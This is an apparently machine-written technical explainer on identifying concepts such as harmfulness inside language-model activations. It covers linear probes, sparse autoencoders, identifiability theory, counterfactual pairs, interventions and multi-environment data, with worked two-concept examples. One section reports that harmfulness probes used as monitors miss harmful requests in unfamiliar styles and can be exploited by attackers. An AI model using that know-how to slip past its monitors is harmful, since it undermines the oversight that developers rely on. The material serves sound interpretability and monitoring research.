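# Identifying safety-relevant concepts inside language models with paired data, interventions and multiple environments

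## What does it mean to identify a concept inside a model?

Concept identification means trying to find, among the numbers a language model computes, the quantity that corresponds to a property people care about, such as the truth of a statement, an intention to deceive or the harmfulness of a request. It is part of interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Developers hope to use such quantities to detect when a model is about to do something dangerous, or to change what it does. Searches usually find a candidate, but several different quantities often fit the same evidence, and a warning system built on the wrong one may pass its tests and fail in use. Causal representation learning, a field between statistics and machine learning, studies which kinds of data are enough to narrow the candidates to one.

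### Activations, concepts and the usual tools

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer and token, the model computes a vector of numbers, often several thousand long, called the activations. A concept is a property that can vary from text to text or from run to run. Nobody observes its value directly, so theorists treat it as a hidden variable. The mixing map is the unknown function that turns concept values into activations.

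Much of the theory assumes that the mixing map is linear. Under this linear representation hypothesis, h = Ac, where h is the activation vector, A is a matrix with one column per concept, and c lists the concept values. Raising a concept's value by one unit adds its column to the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all concepts are represented linearly, from a weak version, in which only some are. It treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings, since researchers have also found clearly nonlinear representations.

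Researchers often use probes and steering vectors. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on labelled examples to read a concept from activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. A steering vector is a vector that an operator adds to the activations while the model runs, to change one aspect of its behaviour. One popular way to compute a steering vector for refusal is to take the average activations on prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average on prompts with which it complies.

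A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels. It is a separate network, smaller than the language model, that learns to reconstruct the model's activations from a few of many possible features. Its training objective combines the reconstruction error with a penalty on feature activity. After training, a person or another language model names a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

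### Identifiability and its degrees

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) defines a statistical model as identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of the observable data. Its example of a non-identifiable model is a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so more tosses give a better estimate of the ratio but never determine μ and σ separately. Non-identifiability comes from the kind of data collected, so a larger sample or a better algorithm cannot fix it.

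A concept is identifiable if all explanations that fit the available data agree on it, apart from stated harmless differences. Explanations that the data cannot distinguish form an equivalence class, and the larger this class is, the less precisely the data determine the concept.

Identification up to permutation and scaling is normally the best achievable result. It recovers each concept individually, but the data do not determine the concepts' order, sign or units. Doubling a concept's values and halving its column in A leaves every activation unchanged, as does renumbering the concepts along with their columns. These ambiguities matter little, because a harmfulness score is still usable in unknown units, and a few labelled examples are enough to name it and set its sign.

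Linear equivalence is much weaker than equivalence up to permutation and scaling. The recovered features equal Lc, where L is some unknown invertible matrix, so each feature may blend harmfulness with vocabulary, tone and length. Together the features retain all the information in c, but no single feature need be interpretable. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) first proves linear equivalence, then uses an extra assumption about the variety of the data and a sparsity constraint, both of which it needs to reach permutation and scaling.

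How precisely a concept must be identified depends on the task. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability claims should use the vocabulary of causal inference, and they match tasks to equivalence classes. For a yes-or-no classifier, they accept recovery up to an affine map (a linear mixture plus a constant), because such a map preserves any separating plane. Steering requires at least the subspace that belongs to the target concept, and editing individual pieces of knowledge requires the individual elements. Even for a classifier, though, choosing the right plane takes labels that distinguish the concept from others that usually occur with it.

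Experimenters score recovery with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average absolute correlation between each true concept and its best-matching learned feature. A score of 1 is perfect. Computing the MCC requires the true concept values, so it only works on synthetic data and texts with labelled concepts.

### An example with two concepts

Let concept 1, written c₁, be the harmfulness of a request, and let concept 2, written c₂, be its alarming vocabulary, meaning how much it uses words such as "kill" or "bomb". Suppose the model has only two activations and A has the columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the first activation is h₁ = c₁ + c₂ and the second is h₂ = c₂. Suppose also that the two concepts are independent Gaussians across a large collection of requests, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

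Anyone who knows A can recover both concepts, since c₁ = h₁ − h₂ and c₂ = h₂. The direction for reading harmfulness, (1, −1), differs from the direction in which harmfulness moves the activations, (1, 0), because vocabulary also affects the first activation and a correct probe has to subtract that effect.

Without knowing A, we have only the unlabelled activations. They follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, which is fully determined by its covariance matrix AAᵀ, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Replacing A with AR, for any rotation R, doesn't change this matrix, because RRᵀ is the identity and so ARRᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ.

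A 45-degree rotation, for instance, turns the columns into roughly (1.41, 0.71) and (0, 0.71). The corresponding hidden variables are (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and (c₂ − c₁)/√2, which are also independent standard Gaussians. The first rises equally with harmfulness and with alarming words, and the second is proportional to the difference between them. These columns and variables reproduce every activation exactly, as do those from any other angle of rotation, so we cannot tell from unlabelled activations alone which direction is harmfulness. The covariance matrix also has only three distinct entries, which are too few to determine the four unknown entries of A.

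The rotated account has an MCC of 0.71 because each true concept has a correlation of that size with both features. No other rotation gives a lower MCC, so in a two-concept experiment, a value of about 0.7 indicates complete mixing, even though it may seem high.

### How far the impossibility extends

The rotation trick works because a Gaussian cloud with equal variances looks the same from every angle. Other distributions have corners or heavy tails that a rotation would move. If the concepts are independent, at most one is Gaussian, and there are as many activations as concepts, then the linear model is identifiable up to permutation and scaling. Independent component analysis, a standard method for separating mixed signals, recovers the original variables by searching for the least Gaussian directions. This works because a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to a Gaussian than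 its parts are.

The other two conditions may not hold for language models. Harmful requests tend to contain alarming words, so harmfulness and alarming wording are unlikely to be independent. Many researchers also suspect that models represent far more features than they have dimensions.

If the mixing map can be nonlinear, independence is not enough to identify the concepts, whatever their distributions. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the argument to a 1952 construction by Darmois. The first "concept" can be any function of the activations. The second is the conditional rank of another chosen activation, which is the share of cases with the same value of the first concept in which that activation falls below its observed value. These ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the value of the first concept, so the two are independent. Almost any quantity can therefore qualify as an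 independent component. Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised the construction in 1999 for observations drawn independently from one distribution.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved a version of this result for modern representation learning. For two or more independent hidden variables, infinitely many invertible transformations preserve the joint distribution while making every new variable depend on every old one. The original and transformed variables can generate identical observations. Any representation a method returns must therefore be entangled with respect to at least one of the two sets, and the observations can't be used to determine which set is real. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that this holds even with infinite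 data.

The same team trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and the tuning settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the team found no way to pick out the good models without true labels. The second finding is the bigger problem for interpretability, because it suggests that even if a run finds the right concepts, its training score may not distinguish it from the others.

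These theorems do not rule out identification in every case. The theorem by Locatello and colleagues covers arbitrary generative processes with independent hidden variables, though they expected it to extend to dependent ones. Real processes may have structure that a method can exploit, provided that the method's assumption about that structure is true of the data. For example, the data may be ordered in time, or an observed variable may shift the distribution of the concepts. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that either kind of structure can make even nonlinear models identifiable.

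Sparsity, which SAEs rely on, can also make features identifiable. Classical results guarantee that sparse features can be recovered when their directions are close enough to perpendicular. Barez and colleagues think the features of large language models probably violate that condition because they are so strongly correlated.

### Readable features and accurate probes

SAEs show the problems we would expect from the theory. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. When the SAEs had 131,000 features and were trained on activations from one part of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, they shared only 30% of their features.

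Later work makes this instability look somewhat less damaging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the stable features carry most of the signal relevant to reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones individually have little effect and respond mainly to rare surface forms. In a synthetic test, SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the same low-dimensional subspace but divided it into different features, so the rotation problem remained within that subspace.

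*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats agreement between runs as a prerequisite for recovering true concepts. If two runs disagree, at least one must be wrong. Even stable results would not be enough to show that the concepts are true, though, because the runs may share an error.

A convincing label doesn't help much either. The position paper by Joshi and colleagues cites experiments in which automatically written feature descriptions scored well even on random structure. A feature can also miss cases that its name implies it covers. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a feature for words starting with S may fail to activate on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" has taken over part of its role. A feature named "harmful request" could similarly fail to activate on one kind of harm, and an operator who watched only that feature would never learn of the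 gap.

Probes use labels, but the labels may not distinguish between the candidate concepts. In the example, suppose that every harmful request in the training set uses alarming words and every harmless one avoids them, so both concepts take the value 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. Two different concepts then have the same labels on all the training data, which is called aliasing. The difference between the two class averages points along (2, 1), so a probe built from it scores requests by 2h₁ + h₂, which equals 2c₁ + 3c₂. This probe gives vocabulary more weight than harmfulness and still classifies the training set perfectly.

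| Request | Activations (h₁, h₂) | Correct probe, h₁ − h₂ | Fitted probe, 2h₁ + h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | (2, 1) | 1 | 5 |
| Harmless, plain words | (−2, −1) | −1 | −5 |
| Harmless, alarming words | (0, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| Harmful, plain words | (0, −1) | 1 | −1 |

A score above zero means "harmful". On the last two rows, which the training set lacked, the fitted probe is wrong both times.

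Something close to this happens with real models. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained harmfulness probes on the activations of seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same datasets, but they recognised only 0 to 43% of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar collections. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar data, with most scores above 95%.

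The researchers then rewrote harmful requests to make the content harmless while keeping the grammar the same, such as by changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8 to 37% of these as harmless, but the figure rose to between 83 and 100% when the researchers paraphrased them. The probes also wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

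A company that used such a probe as its monitor would obstruct programmers while letting through harmful requests written in an unfamiliar style, which attackers could use deliberately. Based on their results, Wang and colleagues doubt that probing reveals a semantic notion of harmfulness, but the results do not show that the activations lack one. In the two-concept example, the correct probe exists, but it fits the training data no better than the other probe. An accurate probe or a readable feature is only a plausible candidate until someone finds data on which its rivals would behave differently.

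### Causal models and weak supervision

Joshi and colleagues, in the position paper, compare the problem of finding such data to telling apart two iron filings, one of them magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference at once. Causal models provide the corresponding tools for concepts.

*From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines a structural causal model as a set of variables, a noise term for each variable, a probability distribution over the noise, and a mechanism that computes each variable from its direct causes and its noise. In the running example, the mechanisms could be c₁ = e₁ and c₂ = b·c₁ + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are noise. If b is zero, the concepts are independent, as assumed so far. If b is 0.5, people with harmful aims tend to choose more alarming words.

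An intervention replaces the mechanism that determines a variable. A hard intervention sets the variable to a constant. A perfect intervention cuts the variable off from its causes but may leave it random, and a soft intervention changes how it depends on its causes without necessarily removing the dependence. A counterfactual concerns one particular case. To compute it, we infer the noise behind that case, change a mechanism, and recompute every variable with the same noise.

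This picture leads to three kinds of data. Each is a form of weak supervision, meaning that it provides information about concepts without giving their values.

A counterfactual pair consists of two versions of the same case, before and after some concepts change, while everything the change doesn't affect stays fixed. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I stop a Python process?" are close to a pair that differs only in vocabulary. Subtracting one version's activation vector from the other's cancels whatever stayed the same. Whoever assembles the pairs may not need to know which concepts changed.

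A concept intervention changes how a concept gets its value, before the model computes any activations. For example, volunteers could write requests, with a coin toss deciding whether each request uses alarming words, regardless of its purpose. This produces a new population of texts in which purpose and wording are unrelated, and these texts need not be paired with texts from the original population.

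An environment is a dataset or context in which the concepts have a different distribution while the mixing map stays the same. For example, questions from a computer-security forum and from a cooking site could serve as two environments, because alarming words are common in one and rare in the other. Environments are the easiest of the three to collect, since they often exist already, but the researcher may have little idea what differs between them. The researcher must also assume that the mixing map stays the same. Using the same model, layer and token position makes this assumption credible but doesn't prove it.

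### Interventions on concepts and on activations

Interpretability researchers often use "intervention" to mean a direct edit to the activations during a model's computation. Examples include steering, deleting a feature, and copying activations from one run into another. These activation interventions show how later layers respond to a changed vector. A concept intervention instead takes effect earlier and passes through the mixing map, so it shows how concepts become activations.

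The example shows how the two differ. Raising alarming vocabulary by one unit in the text moves the activations by (1, 1). Suppose an operator has found, correctly, that h₂ measures vocabulary perfectly, and therefore uses this probe as a steering vector, adding (0, 1) to the activations. Computing the concepts with c₁ = h₁ − h₂ and c₂ = h₂ shows that vocabulary has risen by one unit, but harmfulness has also fallen by one.

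Causal links between concepts create a second gap. When b is 0.5, a writer whose aims become one unit more harmful also uses more alarming words, and the activations move by (1.5, 0.5). Adding the harmfulness column, (1, 0), raises harmfulness but leaves vocabulary unchanged. Either operation is legitimate, and the choice depends on whether the question includes the effect of harmfulness on vocabulary.

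Activation edits have a further limitation, which the position paper by Joshi and colleagues explains using refusal as an example. If activations predict refusal, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, and if editing them changes how often the model refuses, then the edit has that effect under the tested conditions. But the edited direction may not be the model's own refusal variable, because the vector may combine several concepts or exploit a route that the model does not normally use. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, the same team judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method behind them supports. A successful steering experiment is therefore evidence that the edit can change behaviour, but determining which concept it changes requires data that include cases where one candidate concept is present without the others.

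## How do before-and-after pairs reveal hidden concepts?

In the two-concept example, h₁ = c₁ + c₂ and h₂ = c₂, where c₁ is harmfulness and c₂ is alarming vocabulary. Suppose for now that neither concept affects the other and that each counterfactual pair changes exactly one of them. If an editor raises a request's harmfulness by δ and keeps the wording equally alarming, the activations move by δ(1, 0). If the editor changes only how alarming the vocabulary is, again by δ, the activations move by δ(1, 1). The differences from many pairs therefore fall on two lines through the origin, whose directions are the columns of A.

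Every rotation of the true concepts fits unlabelled activations equally well, but before-and-after pairs rule out most of them. The 45-degree rotation, for example, replaces the concepts with (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and (c₂ − c₁)/√2. When harmfulness alone rises by 1, the first rises by 0.71 and the second falls by 0.71, which contradicts the assumption that only one concept changes within a pair. Every other rotation fails in the same way, except multiples of 90 degrees, which only reorder the concepts or flip their signs.

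Inverting the matrix built from the two directions gives the correct readings, h₁ − h₂ and h₂, up to order, sign and units. Someone has to label a few pairs to learn which direction corresponds to harmfulness. The method requires a linear mixing map, pairs that each change only one concept, and some pairs for every concept. It works even if nearly all harmful requests use alarming words, because it assumes nothing about how often the concepts occur together.

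### Pairs without causal effects

Similar reasoning works for nonlinear mixing maps. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) studied pairs of images whose hidden concepts are independent of each other. In its model, the second image copies some of the first image's concept values and draws new values for the other k concepts. The learner does not know which concepts changed.

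Their theorem assumes that the mixing map is smooth with a smooth inverse, that the data are unlimited, and that the learner knows k, which is the same for every pair. It also assumes that, for each concept, there is some chance that it is the only concept copied in both of two randomly chosen pairs. Any model that meets these conditions and reproduces the distribution of pairs recovers every concept separately, up to order and a smooth one-to-one change of scale. A harmfulness score recovered this way would rank requests correctly once someone had fixed its sign, but equal steps in the score might not mean equal steps in harmfulness.

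The proof starts with pairs that have the same set of copied concepts. A candidate representation must keep the right number of features constant within each pair and change the rest. The constant features can depend only on copied concepts and the changing features only on redrawn ones, so the representation separates the two groups of concepts. If only one concept changes, this isolates it. If several change, the proof compares pairs with different copied sets. A feature that stays constant for two such sets can depend only on the concepts they share. The variety condition ensures that, for each concept, there are two sets that have only that concept in common.

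The team tested the idea on five image datasets, using an algorithm that estimated the number of changes instead of taking it as an input. They scored the results for disentanglement, which is 1 when each learned feature helps predict only one true concept. On simple two-dimensional shapes, their better method had a median score of 0.48, against 0.30 for the best method that did not use pairs. On images of cars, the scores were 0.54 and 0.28, but on photographs of toys they were almost equal, at 0.34 and 0.33.

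Pairs also helped researchers choose among trained models. In the 2018 experiments without pairs, researchers had found no way to recognise the good models without true labels. With pairs, models that reconstructed the images more accurately tended to have better disentanglement, so the team could choose models by their reconstruction error.

Labelling the changed concept generally helped an older method when nothing else had changed, but Locatello and colleagues found that it hurt performance when other concepts had changed too. Labelling a pair as differing only in harmfulness, when its tone also differs, could therefore be worse than leaving it unlabelled.

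It is unrealistic to assume that harmfulness and alarming words are independent. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, 2022) allows any continuous distribution of the concepts, including strongly correlated ones, but assumes that the same unknown shifts apply to every case. One shift might add 0.3 to concept 1 in every case, and another might subtract 2 from concept 4. The learner must know how many concepts there are and that each shift changes only one, but need not know which one or by how much.

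The proof has two stages. Let a be the unknown function that turns the true concepts c into the learned features. Training requires that a(c + δ) = a(c) + δ′ for every case, where δ is the true shift and δ′ is the learner's guess. The slope of a must therefore be the same before and after the shift. Under a technical condition, this means that a has no curvature in the direction of δ. The condition excludes functions like c + 0.1 sin(2πc), which rises by exactly 1 whenever c rises by 1 but is not a straight line. If the shifts together cover every direction, the features must equal Lc plus a constant for some invertible matrix L, which establishes only linear equivalence.

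The second stage uses sparsity. Each true shift changes one concept, and the learner considers only guesses that change one feature. L must therefore map each concept to a single feature, so the learned features can differ from the true concepts only by permutation and scaling. The theory also covers some cases in which shifts change overlapping groups of concepts. Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs) later adapted the two-stage approach to language models.

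In synthetic tests with 6, 10 or 20 concepts, Ahuja and colleagues reached an MCC of 0.99 when they applied every shift to every case. Some of these tests used correlated Gaussian concepts, which no method can recover from unpaired observations because of the rotation problem. When each case received only one randomly chosen shift, the MCC for 20 concepts fell to 0.88 with Gaussian concepts and 0.82 with uniformly distributed ones. On images of two to four balls, where each shift moved one ball along one axis, the MCC ranged from 0.975 to 0.994.

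### When one concept causes another

If harmfulness causes alarming vocabulary with strength 0.5, then c₂ = 0.5c₁ + e₂, where the noise e₂ covers everything else that affects the wording, such as the writer's habits. Raising a request's harmfulness by 1 while keeping e₂ fixed moves the activations by (1.5, 0.5), as before. This shift is harmfulness's column plus half of vocabulary's.

A method that assumes only one concept changed would take (1.5, 0.5) as the column for harmfulness and (1, 1) as the column for vocabulary. Inverting the matrix with these columns gives two features. The first, h₁ − h₂, equals c₁, so it still measures harmfulness correctly. The second, 1.5h₂ − 0.5h₁, equals c₂ − 0.5c₁, or e₂. This "vocabulary" feature measures only how much more alarming the wording is than the request's harmfulness predicts. A request with harmfulness 2 and vocabulary 1 scores 0, despite its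 alarming words.

The error thus affects the reading of the effect but not the reading of the cause. If harmfulness causes refusal, for example, a developer who monitors refusal with a feature found this way would detect only the part of refusal that harmfulness does not explain. In steering, the error affects the cause instead, because adding (1.5, 0.5) to the activations to raise harmfulness also raises vocabulary.

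Ahuja and colleagues avoid the issue by comparing a scene just before a change with the same scene just after it, before any consequences follow. If an agent pushes a ball to the edge of a table, the second image shows the ball at the edge and not on the floor. A written request has no such intermediate moment. An editor could still change the harmfulness and keep the vocabulary fixed, which would give a difference of (1, 0). But if the wording is allowed to change with the request's purpose, analyzing the pair requires a theory that includes causal effects.

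### A theorem for causally related concepts

Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, provide such a theory. They assume that each pair arises as follows:

1. Chance sets a noise value for every concept. The causal mechanisms turn the noise into concept values, and the mixing map turns those into the first observation.
2. Chance then selects one concept as the target, or none.
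3. The target undergoes a perfect intervention with new noise, so its new value is random and unrelated to the original case.
4. All other concepts keep their original noise and mechanisms. Any that depend on the target change accordingly, and the mixing map produces the second observation.

The learner sees both observations but not the target. According to the theorem, two models of this kind that produce the same distribution of pairs have the same concepts and causal graph, up to the order of the concepts and a smooth one-to-one change of scale for each. The graph can have any shape without cycles, and the learner doesn't need to know it in advance.

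The theorem assumes that each concept is a single real number and that every concept is the target in some of the pairs. The mixing map must be smooth and invertible, and each mechanism must depend smoothly and invertibly on its own noise. The causal graph must be faithful, meaning that causal effects do not cancel out exactly. The proof shows that any other model that fits the data equally well can differ from the true model only in the permitted ways.

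When an intervention targets vocabulary (c₂), harmfulness (c₁) stays the same. When it targets harmfulness, both concepts usually change, but c₂ − 0.5c₁ stays the same because it equals the noise e₂, which the intervention preserves. Each pair has four concept values, two before and two after, so each of these two equalities restricts its pairs to a three-dimensional surface in a four-dimensional space. In general, a pair has 2n values for n concepts, but the pairs for one target have only n + 1 degrees of freedom, because the n original values and the target's new value determine the rest.

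The surfaces for different targets overlap so little that the probability that a pair lies on two of them is zero. The data are therefore a mixture of separate components, and the rival model must have a matching component for each. This step depends on the shared noise and on each intervention having a single target. It does not yet identify the concepts, because a rival model that used e₂ in place of vocabulary would give the same groups of pairs.

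The proof uses perfect interventions to separate the concepts. When an intervention targets vocabulary, vocabulary's new value c₂′ is independent of the original request, including the request's harmfulness, c₁. The rival that uses e₂ would give the new value as c₂′ − 0.5c₁, which is correlated with harmfulness (about −0.45 if c₁ and c₂′ both have variance 1). The rival therefore does not describe a perfect intervention.

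To prove the general case, the team rescales the target's new value in each model so that it is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only two smooth functions from this interval to itself, x and 1 − x, preserve the even spread. For any fixed values of the other concepts, the function that converts the true value into the rival's value must therefore be one of these two. Changing the other concepts cannot switch the function from one to the other, because the switch would not be smooth. Each of the rival's concepts thus depends on exactly one true concept.

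The argument fails for concepts with circular values, such as an angle, because infinitely many rotations preserve an even spread, and another concept could determine the amount of rotation. Brehmer and colleagues give an example in which two models with circular concepts produce identical pairs despite having different causal graphs. The argument also fails for concepts that take several numbers to describe. If harmfulness consists of severity and type of harm, for example, the theorem would require separate interventions on each.

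Once the concepts are separate, we can recover the causal graph by seeing which ones change when an intervention targets another. Changing harmfulness also changes vocabulary, but not the reverse, so the arrow runs from harmfulness to vocabulary. This reveals all of a concept's direct and indirect causes, and we can then identify the direct ones by checking which of them the concept's mechanism depends on. The method relies on faithfulness, the assumption that a concept's effects on another don't cancel out. For example, harmful aims might make writers use more alarming words but also make them hide their intentions by using fewer. If the two effects cancelled exactly, we would miss the link.

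### Explicit and implicit models

A theorem about all models that fit the data does not show how to find one, so Brehmer and colleagues built two kinds of variational autoencoder. These networks compress each observation into a few random hidden variables and reconstruct the observation from them.

Their explicit latent causal model represents the concepts as hidden variables and contains a causal graph, along with a mechanism for each concept. Training is difficult because the network can't find the graph without the concepts, or the concepts without the graph. The team had to train a separate model for every possible graph and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out data. On six image datasets with three concepts each, this method found the correct graph for four, with disentanglement scores of at least 0.98. The scores on the other two were 0.45 and 0.43. A common failure was to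 find the right links but reverse the direction of some of them. The outcome also depended heavily on the random starting weights, although successful runs had lower errors.

The implicit latent causal model avoids searching over graphs by using noise values as its hidden variables. It calculates the noise that would have produced each observation under the original mechanisms. In the running example, these values are c₁ and c₂ − 0.5c₁. An intervention on harmfulness changes only the first value, and an intervention on vocabulary changes only the second. Each pair therefore again differs in only one value, even though harmfulness affects vocabulary.

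The network estimates the target by finding which noise value changed most, and keeps the other noise values equal across the pair. It also learns functions that convert noise values into concepts, trained so that a target's new value is independent of the original case. These functions implicitly contain the causal graph, which the team extracts after training, either with an existing causal-discovery algorithm or by testing which noise values affect which concepts.

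The researchers compared the implicit model with a similar network that also used pairs but assumed no causal links between concepts, and with an ordinary variational autoencoder that ignored the pairing. The table shows the disentanglement scores.

| Data | Implicit causal model | Pairs, no causal links | No pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic concepts | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Objects under a coloured spotlight | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
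| Robot arm and lights | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

The spotlight images had three concepts: the object's colour, the spotlight's colour and the spotlight's position. The researchers made six versions with different causal graphs. The implicit model scored at least 0.99 on all of them, while the network without causal links scored between 0.60 and 1.00. With the causal-discovery algorithm, the implicit model also gave the right graph every time.

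The robot-arm dataset had four concepts: the position of a simulated arm and the brightness of three lights. The arm could press a button for each light, and the green and blue lights could also turn on the red one. Both paired methods identified the target of every intervention, but the method without causal links scored only 0.34 on disentanglement and made five errors in the graph. We would expect this from the two-concept example, in which the noise values reveal which concept changed but are not themselves the concepts.

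The researchers could also use the trained implicit model either to change a concept alone or to intervene on it. When they changed only the learned arm variable, the reconstructed images showed the arm moving while the lights stayed the same. When they intervened and computed the consequences, the arm's movement could turn on lights, which then affected other lights.

These experiments were small and favourable to the method. The researchers generated the data to follow the assumed process, with 100,000 training pairs for each of the synthetic and spotlight datasets. In further synthetic tests with up to 20 concepts, the implicit model was reliable only up to about 10. It also had difficulty when the lights were either on or off instead of varying continuously, a case that violates the theorem's assumptions. Many safety labels, such as whether a model refused, are also binary.

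### What is lost when an assumption fails

Brehmer and colleagues say that perfect interventions are arguably their least realistic assumption. Suppose editors want rewritten requests to sound natural, so they choose more alarming words for more harmful requests. The new vocabulary is then 0.5c₁ plus new noise. The rival that replaces vocabulary with e₂ now passes the independence test, because the new e₂ is independent of harmfulness. The rival also satisfies every other assumption of the theorem, and it has no causal link between its two concepts.

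A learner that assumes perfect interventions would therefore fit the data perfectly but return the wrong vocabulary feature and the wrong graph. More pairs of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. The harmfulness reading would still be correct, because it is the same in both explanations. The editors could make the intervention perfect by choosing the new level of alarming vocabulary at random, regardless of what each request is for.

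Even if some concepts are never targets, the data may identify part of the model. Suppose all the interventions are perfect but change only harmfulness. Its new values are independent of the original case, which is enough to identify it. But vocabulary could be either c₂ or e₂, so we can't tell from the pairs whether harmfulness affects it. If the interventions instead change only vocabulary, they identify both concepts, because h₁ − h₂ is the same before and after the intervention in every pair and so must be harmfulness, even though no intervention changes it. This agrees with an earlier result, cited by Brehmer and colleagues, that interventions on an effect can identify its causes.

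This method works because harmfulness is the only concept besides vocabulary. If requests also varied in politeness, and no pair changed it, both harmfulness and politeness would stay constant whenever vocabulary changed. The pairs would separate the two from vocabulary but not from each other, so the rotation problem would remain between them. The theorem also can't identify a concept that doesn't affect the observations, and hidden common causes of the concepts remain an unsolved problem.

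Redrawing the noise causes a bigger problem. If someone pairs a harmful request with a harmless one by a different writer, the noise e₂ also differs between them, so the activation difference is some multiple of (1.5, 0.5) plus some multiple of (1, 1). Such differences spread over the whole plane instead of falling on two lines, so they lack the separate components that the first step of the proof needs.

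The average difference can still be informative. If harmfulness rises by 1 on average and the new noise has the same mean as the old, the average difference is (1.5, 0.5). But calculating it requires knowing which pairs had harmfulness as their target, and the result still includes the effect on vocabulary. If all the noise is new, the pairing carries no information, and any identification must come from comparing the two populations as wholes.

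## What can interventions and multiple environments identify without pairs?

When no text in one environment has a counterpart in another, we can still compare the two collections of text as wholes. What we can learn from this depends on how the concepts' distributions differ between the environments.

### Two environments with different variances

In the earlier example, harmfulness (c₁) and alarming vocabulary (c₂) are independent, each with variance 1, and the activations are h₁ = c₁ + c₂ and h₂ = c₂. Their covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), which many different mixing matrices could produce. If a second website receives a wider range of requests, from innocent to extremely harmful, so that harmfulness has variance 4 there and vocabulary still has variance 1, the new covariance matrix has rows (5, 1) and (1, 1).

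Multiplying the second matrix by the inverse of the first gives a matrix with rows (4, −3) and (0, 1). Its eigenvectors, the vectors it stretches without turning, are (1, 0) and (1, 1). These are the columns of A.

This works because each covariance matrix has the form ADAᵀ, where D is a diagonal matrix of the concepts' variances. Multiplying the second covariance matrix by the inverse of the first gives AD₂Aᵀ(AD₁Aᵀ)⁻¹ = A(D₂D₁⁻¹)A⁻¹. The eigenvectors of this product are the columns of A, and its eigenvalues are the ratios of the new variances to the old ones, here 4 and 1. A rotated account no longer fits both websites. For example, the 45-degree rotation gives hidden variables that are independent on the first website but have a covariance of −1.5 on the second.

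If both variances rise fourfold, we learn nothing new, because the second covariance matrix is four times the first. The product is then four times the identity matrix, and every vector is an eigenvector. Two environments are enough for any number of independent concepts if each concept's variance changes by a different factor. If the variance of harmfulness changes but the variances of vocabulary and politeness do not, we can find the column for harmfulness, but we cannot separate the other two concepts from each other.

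Changes in the averages are less useful. Suppose the two websites differ in average harmfulness and average vocabulary, but all the variances are 1. If we rotate the concepts, the results are also independent with variance 1 on both websites and differ between them only in their averages, so we can't rule out any rotation. But if we know that only average harmfulness differs, the difference between the average activations points along the harmfulness column. The usual refusal vector is also a difference of averages and relies on a similar assumption.

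### Nonlinear mixing maps

Covariances are not enough if the mixing map is nonlinear, but we can compare how likely an activation vector is in each dataset. In the example, the logarithm of this likelihood ratio is 0.375c₁² − 0.69. Vocabulary cancels because its distribution is the same on both websites. The mixing map's effect also cancels, because the map stretches or squeezes the space around each vector by the same amount in both datasets. A good classifier trained to predict which website a vector came from would estimate this ratio, which would give us a function of harmfulness alone without anyone labelling requests as harmful.

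Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) developed a general theory of this kind in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*. They assume that each observation comes with an auxiliary variable, such as a class label, a time or the name of the dataset. Given this variable, the concepts must be independent, and their distributions must belong to the exponential family, which includes the Gaussian. The mixing map can be any function that gives different outputs for different sets of concept values, and the observations may contain noise.

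In the simplest case, the log-likelihood ratio between any two environments is a weighted sum of one function of each concept, plus a constant. With n concepts, n + 1 environments that give n sufficiently different ratios determine these functions up to an unknown invertible matrix, which leaves them mixed together. Khemakhem and colleagues report that if distributions in which roughly only the mean changes are excluded, the matrix can often be reduced to a reordering, which separates the concepts. Each concept's scale may still be distorted.

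Independence within each environment is a weaker requirement than independence in the pooled data. Harmful requests and alarming words might both be rare on a cooking site and common on a crime forum. They would then be correlated in the pooled data even if they were unrelated within each site. But if people with harmful aims choose more alarming words, the two concepts will be correlated within each site too.

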